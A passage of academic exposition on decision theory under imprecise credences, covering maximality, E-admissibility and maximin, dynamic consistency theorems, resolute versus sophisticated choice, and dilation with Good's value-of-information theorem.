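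Even without a status quo, choices under maximality do not follow a ranking. When the menu contains only A and B, the agent may choose either. When the improved A is added, the original A is no longer permitted, because the improved ticket pays more in both states, but B is still permitted. If A and B had equal expected utility under a single probability function, B would have been ruled out too. Levi calls this a failure of property β, one of Sen's consistency conditions on choice.

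### E-admissibility and third options

Under maximality, an option is permitted exactly when it would be permitted against each of its rivals alone, so the agent's choices between pairs determine what it may choose from a larger menu. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009), in *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty*, point out that this property characterises the rule.

Pairwise choices do not determine which options E-admissibility permits from a larger menu. E-admissibility permits C against A alone and against B alone, but not when A and B are both available. A ticket D that pays 0.6 either way is also permitted against A alone and against B alone, but the agent may still choose it when both are available, because it is the best of the three for any p from 0.4 to 0.6.

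Levi calls an option like C "second worst". Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast it with a "second best" option, for which they use a sure payoff of 0.5. Levi objects to maximality mainly because it cannot distinguish the two. Maximality compares options only in pairs, so it treats both C and D as incomparable with A and B, and ignores how much better or worse they are.

He also has a more general argument, based on a comparison between choice and belief. Just as one should not judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible, one should not judge an option acceptable if no function still in the credal set makes it best. This seems right if the agent could properly use each function as the standard for the whole choice. A defender of maximality could reply that the agent need not adopt any one function as her standard. On that view, she cannot judge either ticket better than C, because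 C beats A under some functions and B under others.

Levi calls an agent who follows E-admissibility a "quasi-Bayesian". Each of her choices maximises expected utility under some probability function in her credal set, but that function can differ from one decision to the next, as Levi allowed for the two urn bets.

When several options are E-admissible, Levi lets the agent choose among them by a further criterion, such as security. Suppose she measures security by lowest expected utility. When all three tickets are on offer, A and B tie at 0.3, and C's 0.4 does not count because C is not E-admissible. If B is removed, C becomes E-admissible and is more secure than A, so she must choose C. Ticket A is therefore acceptable in the larger menu but not in the smaller one, which violates Sen's property α, a consistency condition that E-admissibility satisfies on its own.

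Levi accepts the result. On his view, the agent considers security only after using her beliefs to eliminate as many options as she can, so considering it does not turn her imprecise credences into precise, pessimistic ones. Gärdenfors and Sahlin took such inconsistencies as a reason to maximise the lowest expected utility from the start.

### Maximin and independence

Maximin ranks all options. The agent values C at 0.4 and both A and B at 0.3. Adding 0.05 to A's payoffs raises its value to 0.35 and breaks the tie, as one would expect if she had been indifferent between A and B.

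The agent values A and B equally but prefers a fair coin toss between them, which she values at 0.5. No probability function can represent these preferences, because a mixture of two equally good options has the same expected utility as each of them.

Her strict preferences can even reverse. She prefers C to A, but her preference changes if each is replaced by a coin toss that gives the original ticket on heads and B on tails. The toss between A and B is worth 0.5 under every p. The toss between C and B averages 0.2 if it rains and 0.7 if it does not, so at p = 0.7 it is worth only 0.35. She therefore prefers the toss between A and B. This violates the independence axiom, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made part of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, at the same chances, must not change the preference between them.

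The preference reverses because B pays off exactly when A doesn't, so mixing in B removes A's uncertainty, whereas C has no uncertainty to remove. Mixing both options with a sure payoff never causes a reversal, because it rescales their lowest expected utilities equally and adds the same amount to each. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms require independence only for such mixtures.

Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, rejects the idea that a maximin agent's preferences are those of someone with a single probability who dislikes unknown odds only enough to break ties. If b, the probability of black in Ellsberg's urn, is 1/3, both of Ellsberg's comparisons are ties, so a tie-breaker could produce the usual choices. Bradley therefore raises the prize on black slightly. An expected-utility maximiser with b = 1/3 would switch to black, but someone who really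 preferred the known odds would not. If b may be anything from 0 to 2/3, a maximin agent never switches, because the bet on black has a lowest expected utility of 0 however large its prize is. This makes the preference robust but unattractive, and it results from including b = 0 in the set.

### What changes when the menu is convex

Maximality and E-admissibility disagree about C only because the menu doesn't include a coin toss between options. Walley showed in his 1991 book that the two rules coincide when the menu contains all mixtures of its options, provided that the credal set is closed and convex. This strengthens Wald's theorem, since the agent's choice maximises expected utility under a probability function from her own credal set.

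The proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. With finitely many states, let x be any option that maximality permits, and write g(y, p) = Eₚ(y) − Eₚ(x) for the advantage of option y over x under p. Since maximality permits x, for every y there is some p in P with g(y, p) ≤ 0. E-admissibility requires a single p in P with g(y, p) ≤ 0 for every y.

Imagine a game in which one player picks y from the menu to make the advantage large, and the other picks p from the credal set to make it small. The advantage is linear in y and in p, both sets are convex, and P is closed and bounded. In these circumstances the minimax theorem says that it makes no difference which player has to move first:

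highest over y of [lowest over p of g(y, p)] = lowest over p of [highest over y of g(y, p)].

("Highest" means the least upper bound if the menu does not contain its own limit points.) The left side is at most zero because, whichever y the first player picks, some p in P gives y no advantage over x. So the right side is at most zero too, and there is a single p* in P under which no option on the menu is better than x, which makes x E-admissible. Conversely, E-admissible options are always maximal, so the two rules agree.

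Convexity of the credal set matters as much as convexity of the menu. Suppose the menu contains A, B and all their mixtures, but the agent's credal set contains only p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. Maximality permits a fair coin toss between A and B, because every other mixture does worse than the toss under one of the two probabilities. But the toss is worth only 0.5 under either, while ticket B is worth 0.7 at p = 0.3 and ticket A is worth 0.7 at p = 0.7. The toss is best only at p = 0.5, which is not in her set.

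The significance of Walley's result depends on how often menus are convex. According to Levi, Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that they are. Levi replies that such menus are the exception, and that if every menu contained all mixtures of its options, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options. Levi seems to be right about ordinary choices, especially since an agent who tosses her own coin to decide may not abide by the result.

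Maximin choices from a convex menu are also E-admissible if the menu is closed and bounded. Let V(p) be the expected utility of the best option on the menu under p. V(p) reaches its minimum over P at some function p*, which is called least favourable. The minimax theorem, applied this time to Eₚ(y) itself, implies that the highest expected utility the agent can guarantee is V(p*). A maximin choice guarantees that amount, so it has expected utility of at least V(p*) under p*. No option on the menu can exceed V(p*) under p*, by the definition of V, so the maximin choice is best under p* and therefore E-admissible.

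For A, B and their mixtures, V(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, and it is lowest at p = 0.5. If A's prize is doubled, so that it pays 2 if it rains, V(p) becomes the larger of 2p and 1 − p, which is lowest at p = 1/3. The agent then takes A with a chance of 1/3 and B with a chance of 2/3, which guarantees her 2/3 whether or not it rains. If B's prize is doubled instead, the least favourable function has p = 2/3.

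Each of the three choices maximises expected utility for exactly one value of p, and that value differs each time. An agent with p = 0.5 would take whichever ticket had the doubled prize. To an observer who insisted on a single probability, the maximin agent would seem to think rain less likely whenever someone offered her more for it, though she need not think so. Troffaes describes maximin as a game against nature, in which nature chooses the distribution that hurts the agent most, but this least favourable distribution comes from the calculation and the agent may never have considered it.

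### Representation by a set

A single function cannot reproduce the choices that these agents would make from every menu, but a set of functions sometimes can. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, modified the axioms of Savage, Anscombe and Aumann and others to allow preferences with gaps. They proved that preferences obeying the new axioms can be represented by a set of expected utilities. Their 2009 paper extends the theory from pairs to menus of any size. It begins with a choice function, which says for each menu which options are acceptable, and its main axioms are easy to put in words:

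- Adding options to a menu never makes a rejected option acceptable.
- Deleting rejected options never makes another rejected option acceptable.
- Mixing every option with the same further option, at the same chances, does not change which ones the agent rejects.
- If an option is rejected when all mixtures are available, it is also rejected when they are not.

There is also a continuity axiom, along with axioms about options that pay at least as much as others in every state. Maximin violates the axiom about mixing with a further option, a version of independence. Maximality violates the last axiom on the list, because it permits choosing C from the three tickets but not when mixtures are also available. Seidenfeld and colleagues regard this as the key difference between the two rules, and as the reason each permits choices that are not best under any function.

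If a choice function satisfies all the axioms, there is a fixed set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function, such that an option is acceptable exactly when it has the highest expected utility for at least one pair. This is the same rule as E-admissibility, except that the set may have any shape. The utility of a prize may vary a little from state to state, but for any margin, however small, some pair in the set keeps the variation within that margin except on states whose total probability is also within it. The paper gives a further condition under which the variation disappears.

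Choices can reveal exactly which probability functions belong to the set, so the set is more than a convenient fiction. To test whether it contains a probability of rain of p = 0.4, we can offer the agent three options: 0.4 for sure, 1 if it rains, or 2/3 if it does not. At p = 0.4 all three are worth 0.4. At any higher p, betting on rain is better than the sure payoff, and at any lower p, betting against rain is better. So the sure payoff is acceptable only if 0.4 is in the set. It is acceptable to an agent whose set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, but not to one whose set contains only 0.3 and 0.7. Pairwise choices cannot distinguish these two agents, because an option that is at least as good as another at some p between 0.3 and 0.7 is also at least as good at one of the endpoints. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that any two different credal sets lead to different choices from some finite menu,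 provided that the agent chooses by this rule and her utilities are fixed.

They use a medical example to show why the shape of the set can matter. The right treatment depends only on whether the patient is allergic. One expert gives an allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunny weather 0.2, while a second gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both regard the allergy and the weather as independent. The right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the first expert values the treatment for non-allergic patients at 0.6 and the other treatment at 0.4, and the second reverses these values. A third option is to pay 0.01 and let the weather decide, giving the treatment for allergic patients if it is sunny and the other if it is cloudy. Each expert values this option at 0.55, so neither would choose it.

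But under the even average of the two experts' functions, each ordinary treatment is worth 0.5, and letting the weather decide is still worth 0.55. Averaging has introduced a correlation that neither expert believes in, since the probability of an allergy given sunshine is now 0.56. If the credal set must be convex, as Levi, Walley, and Gilboa and Schmeidler all require, E-admissibility permits the agent to pay for a weather report to choose a medical treatment. If the set contains only the two experts' functions, E-admissibility forbids this. Maximality and maximin do worse. Even with the set of two, maximality permits paying for the report, and maximin requires it, because each ordinary treatment could be worth as little as 0.4. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that credal sets need not be convex, though they note that Levi sees the example differently.

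The example also depends on treating "pay, look at the weather, then treat" as a single option. Suppose instead that the agent can either treat the patient now, or pay to see the weather and choose a treatment afterwards. The rules for sequential choice that Seidenfeld and colleagues endorse do not permit her to pay, whether or not her credal set is convex. So with a convex set, E-admissibility permits the plan when it is offered as one option, but the sequential rules do not permit its first step when she must carry it out in stages.

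## Theorems on dynamic consistency, 1976 to 2002

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. It becomes a decision tree if the agent learns whether the drawn ball is yellow before she bets. If it isn't, she picks red or black and wins $100 if she is right. If it is yellow, she has no choice to make, and she gets nothing in one version of the tree and $100 in the other.

Before the draw, she can plan to pick either red or black if the ball isn't yellow. In the tree where yellow pays nothing, these plans have the same payoffs as Ellsberg's bets I (on red) and II (on black). In the tree where yellow pays $100, they have the same payoffs as bets III (on red or yellow) and IV (on black or yellow). Someone with Ellsberg's preferences, for I over II and for IV over III, therefore wants in advance to pick red in the first tree and black in the second.

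But once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, both trees offer her the same choice between $100 if it's red and $100 if it's black. In decision theory, consequentialism holds that a choice at any point in a tree depends only on what can still happen from there, so she must have the same preference between red and black in both trees. Dynamic consistency requires her to prefer red in one tree and black in the other, so she can't satisfy both principles.

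Suppose she follows maximin and her credal set contains every probability of black, b, from 0 to 2/3. Before the draw, she has Ellsberg's preferences. When she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she conditions every probability function in her set on that fact. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. She therefore prefers red in both trees. In the tree where yellow pays $100, this means she abandons her plan and ends up with bet III.

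Her preferences among the four bets don't determine which requirement she will violate. Siniscalchi (2011) points out that even expected utility theory needs a further assumption about later preferences before it applies to a tree, usually that the agent conditions on what she learns. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, thinks the conflict depends on a hidden assumption that comparing bets I and II in advance is the same as comparing plans for the contingency of learning "not yellow". He argues that the contingencies an agent has in mind may differ from events of this kind, and that dynamic consistency should concern the ones she has in mind. This seems most persuasive for an agent who is unsure how she will react to the news. The maximin agent knows what her credal set will be if the ball isn't yellow, so it is hard to see what other contingency she would be planning for.

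### From the urn to the sure-thing principle

The argument works for any bets with the same structure. Let E be a proposition that the agent does not treat as negligible, and let f and g be acts with the same outcomes wherever E is false. Now change those shared outcomes to something else, in the same way for both acts, and call the results f′ and g′. In the urn, E is "the ball isn't yellow", f and g are bets I and II, and f′ and g′ are bets III and IV. Then:

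- By dynamic consistency, she prefers f to g in advance if and only if she would prefer f to g after learning E.
- By consequentialism, she would prefer f to g after learning E if and only if she would then prefer f′ to g′, since the acts differ only in what happens if E is false.
- By dynamic consistency again, she would prefer f′ to g′ after learning E if and only if she prefers f′ to g′ in advance.

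So she prefers f to g in advance if and only if she prefers f′ to g′, which is Savage's sure-thing principle. The derivation also assumes that she values a plan in a decision tree as she would value a single bet with the same payoffs.

Conversely, if her advance preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, she can form later preferences that satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. To decide between two acts after learning E, she can give them any shared outcomes where E is false and follow her advance preference between the resulting acts. The principle guarantees that her choice of shared outcomes makes no difference.

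No step requires her to have a preference between every pair of acts, which matters for imprecise credences. Suppose she prefers one act to another only when every function in her credal set gives it higher expected utility, as in Bewley's theory. Under any one function, the advantage of act f over act g depends only on the states where their outcomes differ, so changing their shared outcomes can't affect it. She therefore satisfies the sure-thing principle. If every function gives E a positive probability and she conditions them all, she also satisfies dynamic consistency, because conditioning is dynamically consistent for each function separately. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) calls the link between dynamic consistency and this way of updating a kind of "folk theorem", discussed earlier by Bewley and by Epstein and Le Breton.

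In the urn example, this agent has no preference between bets I and II, or between III and IV, because b could be above or below 1/3. She also has no preference between red and black after the news. Dynamic consistency and consequentialism therefore do not by themselves force an agent to have a single probability function. The theorems also need an assumption that rules out gaps in her preferences.

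### Three theorems and where completeness enters

Peter Hammond's 1976 paper on dynamic consistency concerns agents whose tastes change over time but who face no risk or uncertainty, so it has no direct bearing on credal sets. He extended his approach to uncertainty in 1988, and his *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) restates and refines the theorem. The other two results are in Epstein and Le Breton's *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (1993) and Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002).

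| Theorem | Objects of choice | Completeness | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Acts whose outcomes are lotteries with known chances | Follows from how he defines preference | A transitive ranking that obeys independence and the sure-thing principle |
| Epstein and Le Breton | Savage's acts | Assumed | One probability function, though not necessarily expected utility |
| Ghirardato | Savage's acts | Assumed | Expected utility with Bayesian updating |

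Hammond considers an agent's behaviour in every finite decision tree, including the subtree that remains after each choice or piece of news. He requires that, at each point, the outcomes her permitted behaviour can lead to are exactly those she would permit if she chose once from a menu of all the outcomes the rest of the tree makes possible. This requirement is stronger than consequentialism as defined above, because it also makes the shape of the tree irrelevant.

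The independence axiom can be derived from dynamic consistency using a decision tree with a coin toss. Suppose the agent chooses between x and y if the coin lands heads, and gets z if it lands tails. If she chose a plan before the toss, she would be choosing between a lottery over x and z and a lottery over y and z. After heads, she chooses between x and y. Dynamic consistency requires these choices to agree, so mixing x and y with z cannot change her preference between them. A maximin agent can violate this requirement. Suppose ticket A pays 1 if it rains, B pays 1 if it doesn't, and C pays 0.4 either way. Her credal set contains every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7, the coin is fair, and she gets B on tails. Before the toss, she plans to take A on heads, because A on heads and B on tails have a combined expected value of 0.5 whatever the probability of rain. After heads, she prefers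 C, because A's lowest expected value is only 0.3.

Hammond allows only positive chances in his trees. If a branch had a chance of zero, nothing the agent did on it would affect the overall lottery, so every choice there would be acceptable, and the agent would have to be indifferent between all outcomes. By also assuming continuity and that the agent's tastes do not vary with the state of the world, he obtains subjective expected utility with a positive probability for every state.

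His agent "weakly prefers" x to y if she may choose x when only x and y are available. Since she must be permitted to choose at least one of them, this relation is complete by definition. An agent who cannot compare A and B therefore counts as indifferent between them. The theorem shows that her permitted choices must be transitive, a requirement that an agent with gaps in her preferences can violate. It doesn't show that she has compared A and B, or that she ought to.

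Suppose she follows maximality and can either take an improved ticket A, with 0.05 added to both payoffs, or move on and choose between the original A and B. If she chose once from all three tickets, she could take the improved A or B, but not the original A. In the tree, she may move on, since that can lead to B, and she may then take the original A because the improved ticket is no longer available. Her permitted choices can therefore lead to an outcome that she could not permissibly choose from all three tickets at once. The same happens under E-admissibility. Hammond concludes that his condition excludes both incomparable options and the use of a range of probabilities instead of one. Still, she may also take B after moving on, and if she always did so, she would never end up with the original A.

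Epstein and Le Breton start from Savage's axioms without the sure-thing principle and assume that preferences are complete. Elga and Gustafsson explain that these axioms, together with dynamic-consistency assumptions, imply a representation based on a unique probability function. The agent ranks acts by the probabilities this function assigns to their outcomes, but she need not maximise expected utility. For instance, she could care more about avoiding the worst outcome than expected utility allows.

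Epstein and Le Breton keep the axiom that the size of the prize doesn't affect which proposition the agent would rather bet on. A maximin agent satisfies this axiom, because she values a prize of $x on a proposition at $x times the proposition's lowest probability. So if she meets the other axioms, the theorem applies to her, and she must violate dynamic consistency whenever no single probability function fits her preferences. But the theorem doesn't apply to someone who would rather bet on red when the prize is $10 and on black when it is $10,000. Elga and Gustafsson cite several authors who defend letting beliefs depend on the stakes. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent who prefers one option to another only when all her probability functions agree, because her preferences are incomplete.

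Ghirardato's theorem is closest to the derivation from the urn. He assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences both before and after each piece of news. He also assumes consequentialism, which means that once she learns E, she is indifferent between acts with the same outcomes wherever E is true. Together with dynamic consistency and the rest of his axioms, these assumptions imply that she has a single probability function, which she updates by conditioning. She therefore has a plan representation as well as a ranking representation.

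Unlike Hammond, Ghirardato does not use lotteries with known chances, so someone who rejects the Anscombe-Aumann treatment of coin tosses can object to Hammond's argument for independence but not, on those grounds, to Ghirardato's result. A maximin agent with Ellsberg's preferences still has to give up dynamic consistency, consequentialism or one of Ghirardato's other axioms. An agent with incomplete preferences can keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism.

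### Giving up independence or giving up a complete ordering

Hammond's theorem rules out maximin because it violates independence, and maximality because it does not order the options. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argues that violating independence is worse than violating ordering. His theorem concerns agents who have complete preferences, satisfy dominance and continuity conditions, and use backward induction, working out what they would choose at the end of a decision tree and then reasoning back to the start. If such an agent violates independence, then in some trees she ends up with something she initially considered worse than what she could have secured.

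The rain tickets illustrate this. A fair coin gives the agent ticket A on heads and ticket B on tails, and after the toss she may swap her ticket for a sure 0.31. Under maximin, she values either ticket at 0.3, so she will swap whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, someone offers her a sure 0.4 to give up the whole arrangement. She foresees that the toss would leave her with 0.31, so she accepts. But if she had refused and then kept her ticket, her expected payoff would have been 0.5 whether or not it rained.

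Seidenfeld's argument uses the principle that if an agent is indifferent between two options at some choice point, replacing one with the other should not change whether a plan is acceptable. Suppose the sure payoff after the toss is 0.3 instead of 0.31. The maximin agent is then indifferent between keeping her ticket and swapping it, whether she holds A or B. Yet replacing both tickets with 0.3 turns a plan worth 0.5 into one worth 0.3.

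An agent who follows Levi's E-admissibility does not violate this principle. She is indifferent between two options only if they have the same expected utility under every function in her credal set, so replacing one with the other does not change the plan's expected utility under any of those functions. She may choose either A or a sure 0.31 without being indifferent between them.

This advantage is smaller than it looks if she also uses security to choose among E-admissible options, as Levi allows. If she measures security by lowest expected utility, she will swap either ticket for 0.31. She will foresee this and take the 0.4 before the toss, as the maximin agent does. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, describes Levi's theory as relaxing "at least" ordering. The words "at least" are needed because choosing by security also violates independence.

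Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen replied to Seidenfeld in the same journal. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, Hammond (1988), in *Orderly Decision Theory*, argues against any weakening of expected utility theory, while McClennen (1988), in *Ordering and Independence*, would rather give up independence than ordering. McClennen also objected that the principle about indifference begs the question. Someone who rejects independence thinks the value of ticket A depends on what accompanies it, so she has no reason to agree that A and a sure 0.3 are interchangeable within a larger plan.

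Seidenfeld responded with a separate proof of the principle, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz disputed, most recently in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*. McClennen's objection seems fair, but it doesn't help the agent who took the 0.4, because she was never indifferent. She only foresaw her later choices and took what she strictly preferred, so anyone defending her has to say she should have made those later choices differently.

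Levi (1991), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, disagrees with Hammond instead. He considers a tree in which one option leads to a choice between 1 and 2, and another leads to a choice between 3 and 4. On his view, an agent at the start can choose which pair to face, but she can't yet choose 1, because that depends on a decision she will make later. She can value her acts entirely by their consequences and still deny that the tree is equivalent to a single menu of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The agent who may end up with the original ticket A could defend herself in the same way. But this does not explain why she should be willing to take a ticket after passing up one that pays 0.05 more in every state.

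### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

When an agent's preferences change partway through a decision tree, what she does depends on how she treats her future choices. A **naive** agent starts on whichever plan she now likes best, without asking whether she will stick to it. A **sophisticated** agent predicts what she will choose later and picks the best first step given those predictions. A **resolute** agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even if she would choose differently when facing the later choice on its own. Elga and Gustafsson trace the distinction between naive and sophisticated choice to Robert Pollak's work in 1968 and Hammond's in 1976, and resolute choice to McClennen.

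In the urn tree where yellow pays nothing, all three pick red, as they planned. In the tree where yellow pays $100, the maximin agent plans to pick black but prefers red once she learns that the ball isn't yellow. To see how her foresight matters, suppose that before the draw she can pay $10 to have someone else bet on black for her if the ball isn't yellow. Her utility is linear in dollars, and her credal set contains every b from 0 to 2/3.

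| Way of choosing | Before the draw | If the ball isn't yellow | Result | Lowest expected value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps her $10 and plans to pick black | Picks red | Bet III | $33.33 |
| Sophisticated | Pays $10 | Has no choice left | Bet IV minus $10 | $56.67 |
| Resolute | Keeps her $10 and plans to pick black | Picks black | Bet IV | $66.67 |

The naive agent sees no reason to pay for a bet she expects to place anyway, and ends up with a bet she disliked in advance. The sophisticated agent correctly predicts that she would pick red, so it is worth her while to pay. But whatever colour the ball is, she finishes with $10 less than if she had kept her money and picked black. *Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities* warns more generally that agents who are both sophisticated and consequentialist can adopt a strategy that another available strategy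 beats.

McClennen's book on dynamic choice makes it clear which requirement each agent gives up. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), he argues that Hammond's single principle works much like four separate conditions:

- **Simple reduction:** when the agent makes a single choice at the start, she judges plans by the outcomes they may lead to.
- **Normal-form and extensive-form coincidence:** she acts in a tree as she would if she chose a whole plan at the start.
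- **Dynamic consistency:** she carries out her plans.
- **Separability:** at each later point, she chooses as she would if the tree began there.

Separability is the condition this section has called consequentialism. The naive agent violates dynamic consistency, because she plans to pick black and then picks red. The sophisticated agent carries out every plan she adopts, but she pays $10 for a bet that she would have got for free by choosing a whole plan at the start. The resolute agent violates only separability. When yellow pays $100 she picks black, although she would pick red if someone offered her the same two bets as a new choice.

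### Does a later self have reason to follow the plan?

The economist Mark Machina defended giving up consequentialism in *Dynamic consistency and non-expected utility models of choice under uncertainty* (1989). Someone whose preferences violate independence does not treat the parts of a gamble as separable before it is resolved, and Machina saw no reason for her to start doing so partway through. On his view, a risk she took still matters after it fails to materialise.

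His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either. After the toss, the losing child asks for another, pointing out that their mother prefers a toss to giving the treat to the winner. She can reasonably refuse, because the child has already had a fair chance. If she ignored earlier tosses, she might keep tossing forever.

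Machina's agent can treat the urn in the same way. When yellow pays $100, picking black gives her a known 2/3 chance of winning overall, while picking red leaves her overall chance uncertain. If she continues to evaluate the whole gamble after the news, she still prefers black. When yellow pays nothing, she prefers red for the same kind of reason. She is therefore dynamically consistent, because her later self favours the plan.

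Elga and Gustafsson use a lottery to question whether such a preference is reasonable after the news. Suppose a number is drawn from 1 to 500 and you learn that it was either 5 or 18. You can then compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on those two numbers. What they would have paid on the other 498 seems irrelevant, however unclear your evidence about the draw may be. Their principle that payoffs in ruled-out cases are irrelevant applies only to your preferences after learning something, unlike the sure-thing principle, which applies to your preferences beforehand. So an ambiguity-averse agent can accept that yellow's payoff matters before the draw and still agree that it stops mattering once she knows the ball isn't yellow.

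The mother's case is different because a treat that a child won in a fair toss is not the same outcome as one that a parent handed out as a favour. Hammond allows psychological regret to count as part of an outcome, and fairness can count in the same way. The mother can then look only to the future and still refuse a second toss. In the urn case, an extra $100 on yellow doesn't change what it is like to win $100 on black, unless the agent cares about something besides money.

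McClennen defends resolute choice by how well the resolute agent does, which doesn't require the past to change the value of the remaining bets. She gets bet IV without paying the $10, so both naive and sophisticated agents would be better off, by the standards they hold in advance, if they could be resolute. This is a good reason to want the ability to keep to a plan, but it's less clear that it is a reason to pick black when the time comes to choose. By then the agent has already saved the $10, and picking red won't make her pay it. If she evaluates the remaining bets on their own, red has at least a 1/3 chance of winning, while black might have no chance at all.

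*Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities* treats the agent as several selves who have to agree on a strategy, and proposes that they aim for one that no other available strategy beats. The agent's preferences at each point may then remain consequentialist even though her behaviour does not. In the urn example, the selves before and after the news can agree that paying $10 for black is worse than getting black for free. But neither bet III nor bet IV does better for every colour, so the selves can't choose between red and black just by avoiding beaten strategies, and the later self would still need a reason to let the earlier one decide.

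An agent who follows maximality has no preference between red and black after the news, since red is better when b is below 1/3 and black is better when b is above it. If she had planned to pick black, she may still wonder why her plan should decide the matter, but unlike the maximin agent, she can follow it without choosing a bet that she now ranks lower.

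## Paying to avoid free evidence, 1967 to 2023

The sophisticated maximin agent with Ellsberg's urn paid $10 to have no choice left to make once she heard about the ball. She could also pay not to hear news that would lead her to choose badly by her current standards. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to do this.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose from a menu, and can first find out which of the propositions E₁, …, Eₖ is true, where exactly one of them is. Write p(Eᵢ) for the probability of Eᵢ and V(x | Eᵢ) for the expected utility of option x given Eᵢ. Let a be the option she would choose without looking at the evidence, and let bᵢ be the best option given Eᵢ. If she doesn't look, she expects

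p(E₁)V(a | E₁) + … + p(Eₖ)V(a | Eₖ).

If she looks, conditions on what she learns and then takes the best option, she expects

p(E₁)V(b₁ | E₁) + … + p(Eₖ)V(bₖ | Eₖ).

Each term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term in the first, because bᵢ is the best option given Eᵢ. So she never expects to lose by looking, and she expects to gain if some answer with positive probability would make another option better than a.

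In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) illustrate this with two urns. Urn X holds 8 black marbles and 2 white ones, and urn Y holds 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and the agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If she doesn't know which urn the coin selected, the bet has an expected value of 1. If she finds out first, she bets when the urn is X, where the bet is worth 2.2, and declines when it is Y, where the bet is worth −0.2. Her expected value if she looks first is therefore 1.1, although half the time she will be disappointed to learn that the urn is Y.

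The evidence must be free, meaning that looking at it costs the agent nothing and doesn't change how much she values the outcomes. Learning how a novel ends, for example, is not free if it makes her enjoy reading the novel less. She must also expect to condition on what she learns. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that if she is unsure about this, rationality can require her to turn down free and relevant information even if she is an expected-utility maximiser. An agent with a credal set may be sure that she will condition every function in it, but the option she then chooses may not be the best one under a given function, so the second sum can overstate what she will get.

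### Dilation

Let H be the proposition that a fair coin lands heads, and let U be an unrelated proposition that the agent knows little about. Every function in her credal set gives H probability 0.5 and treats H and U as independent, but the probability of U, written u, can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. After the toss, someone who knows the truth about both offers to tell her whether H and U "match", meaning they are both true or both false.

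Under any function in the set, the probability of a match is 0.5u + 0.5(1 − u) = 0.5. The probability that H is true and matches U is 0.5u. So:

- Given a match, the probability of H is 0.5u/0.5 = u.
- Given a mismatch, the probability of H is 0.5(1 − u)/0.5 = 1 − u.

Either way, her probabilities for H spread from 0.5 to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. This is called dilation, in which the probabilities for a proposition spread out whichever way the evidence turns out. Good, Seidenfeld and Walley had noticed examples before Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in general in 1993.

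Suppose a fair coin selects one of two urns, and a marble is drawn from it at random. The agent knows only that each urn holds ten marbles, and that ten of the twenty are black and ten white. Before she learns which urn was selected, the probability of black is 0.5. Afterwards it could be anything from 0 to 1, because she doesn't know how the colours are divided between the urns.

Dilation looks less odd given what she has learned. After hearing "match", she knows that H is true if and only if U is, so she can't be more definite about H than she is about U. Each function in her set also stays precise. The function with u = 0.9 raises the probability of H to 0.9 after a match and lowers it to 0.1 after a mismatch, and the function with u = 0.1 does the opposite.

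### Paying not to look

Now offer her a bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if H is true, so that she gains 0.6 or loses 0.4. Before the evidence, it is worth 0.1 under every function in her set. After either answer, it is worth anything from −0.3 to 0.5. A maximin agent therefore accepts the bet if she hasn't looked and declines it if she has. If she foresees this, she expects nothing from looking, and will pay any amount below 0.1 to avoid it. Suppose she pays 0.05:

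| Plan | If H | If not H | Expected value when P(H) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, don't look, bet | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Look, bet whatever the answer | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Look, decline whatever the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she looked and then bet whatever the answer, she would end up 0.05 better off than if she paid, whether or not H is true. So no probability function makes her plan best, even one that lies outside her credal set, treats the coin as biased or correlates H with U. Declining the bet after either answer is easier to represent as expected-utility maximisation, since someone who gave H a probability of 0.2 would also decline.

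Yet each of her choices has a one-choice representation. She correctly forecasts that she will end up with nothing if she looks, because she would not carry out the second plan, although it is in the tree. Given that forecast, paying is better under every function in her set, and so is the bet that follows.

Good's theorem applies to each function in the set separately. An agent whose only credence function had u = 0.9 would look, bet after a match, decline after a mismatch, and expect 0.25. One with u = 0.5 would bet after either answer and expect 0.1. Looking is worth at least 0.1 under every function, provided the agent uses the same function for the later choice. The maximin agent uses a different function after each answer, declining after a match because u could be as low as 0.1 and after a mismatch because it could be as high as 0.9.

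Bradley and Steele credit earlier examples of such payments to Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) and to Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004). All these examples rely on dilation. Grünwald and Halpern argue that someone who represents her uncertainty with a set of probability functions is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what she wants to predict. In the coin example, she could avoid the payment by looking, keeping her probability of 0.5 for H and taking the bet.

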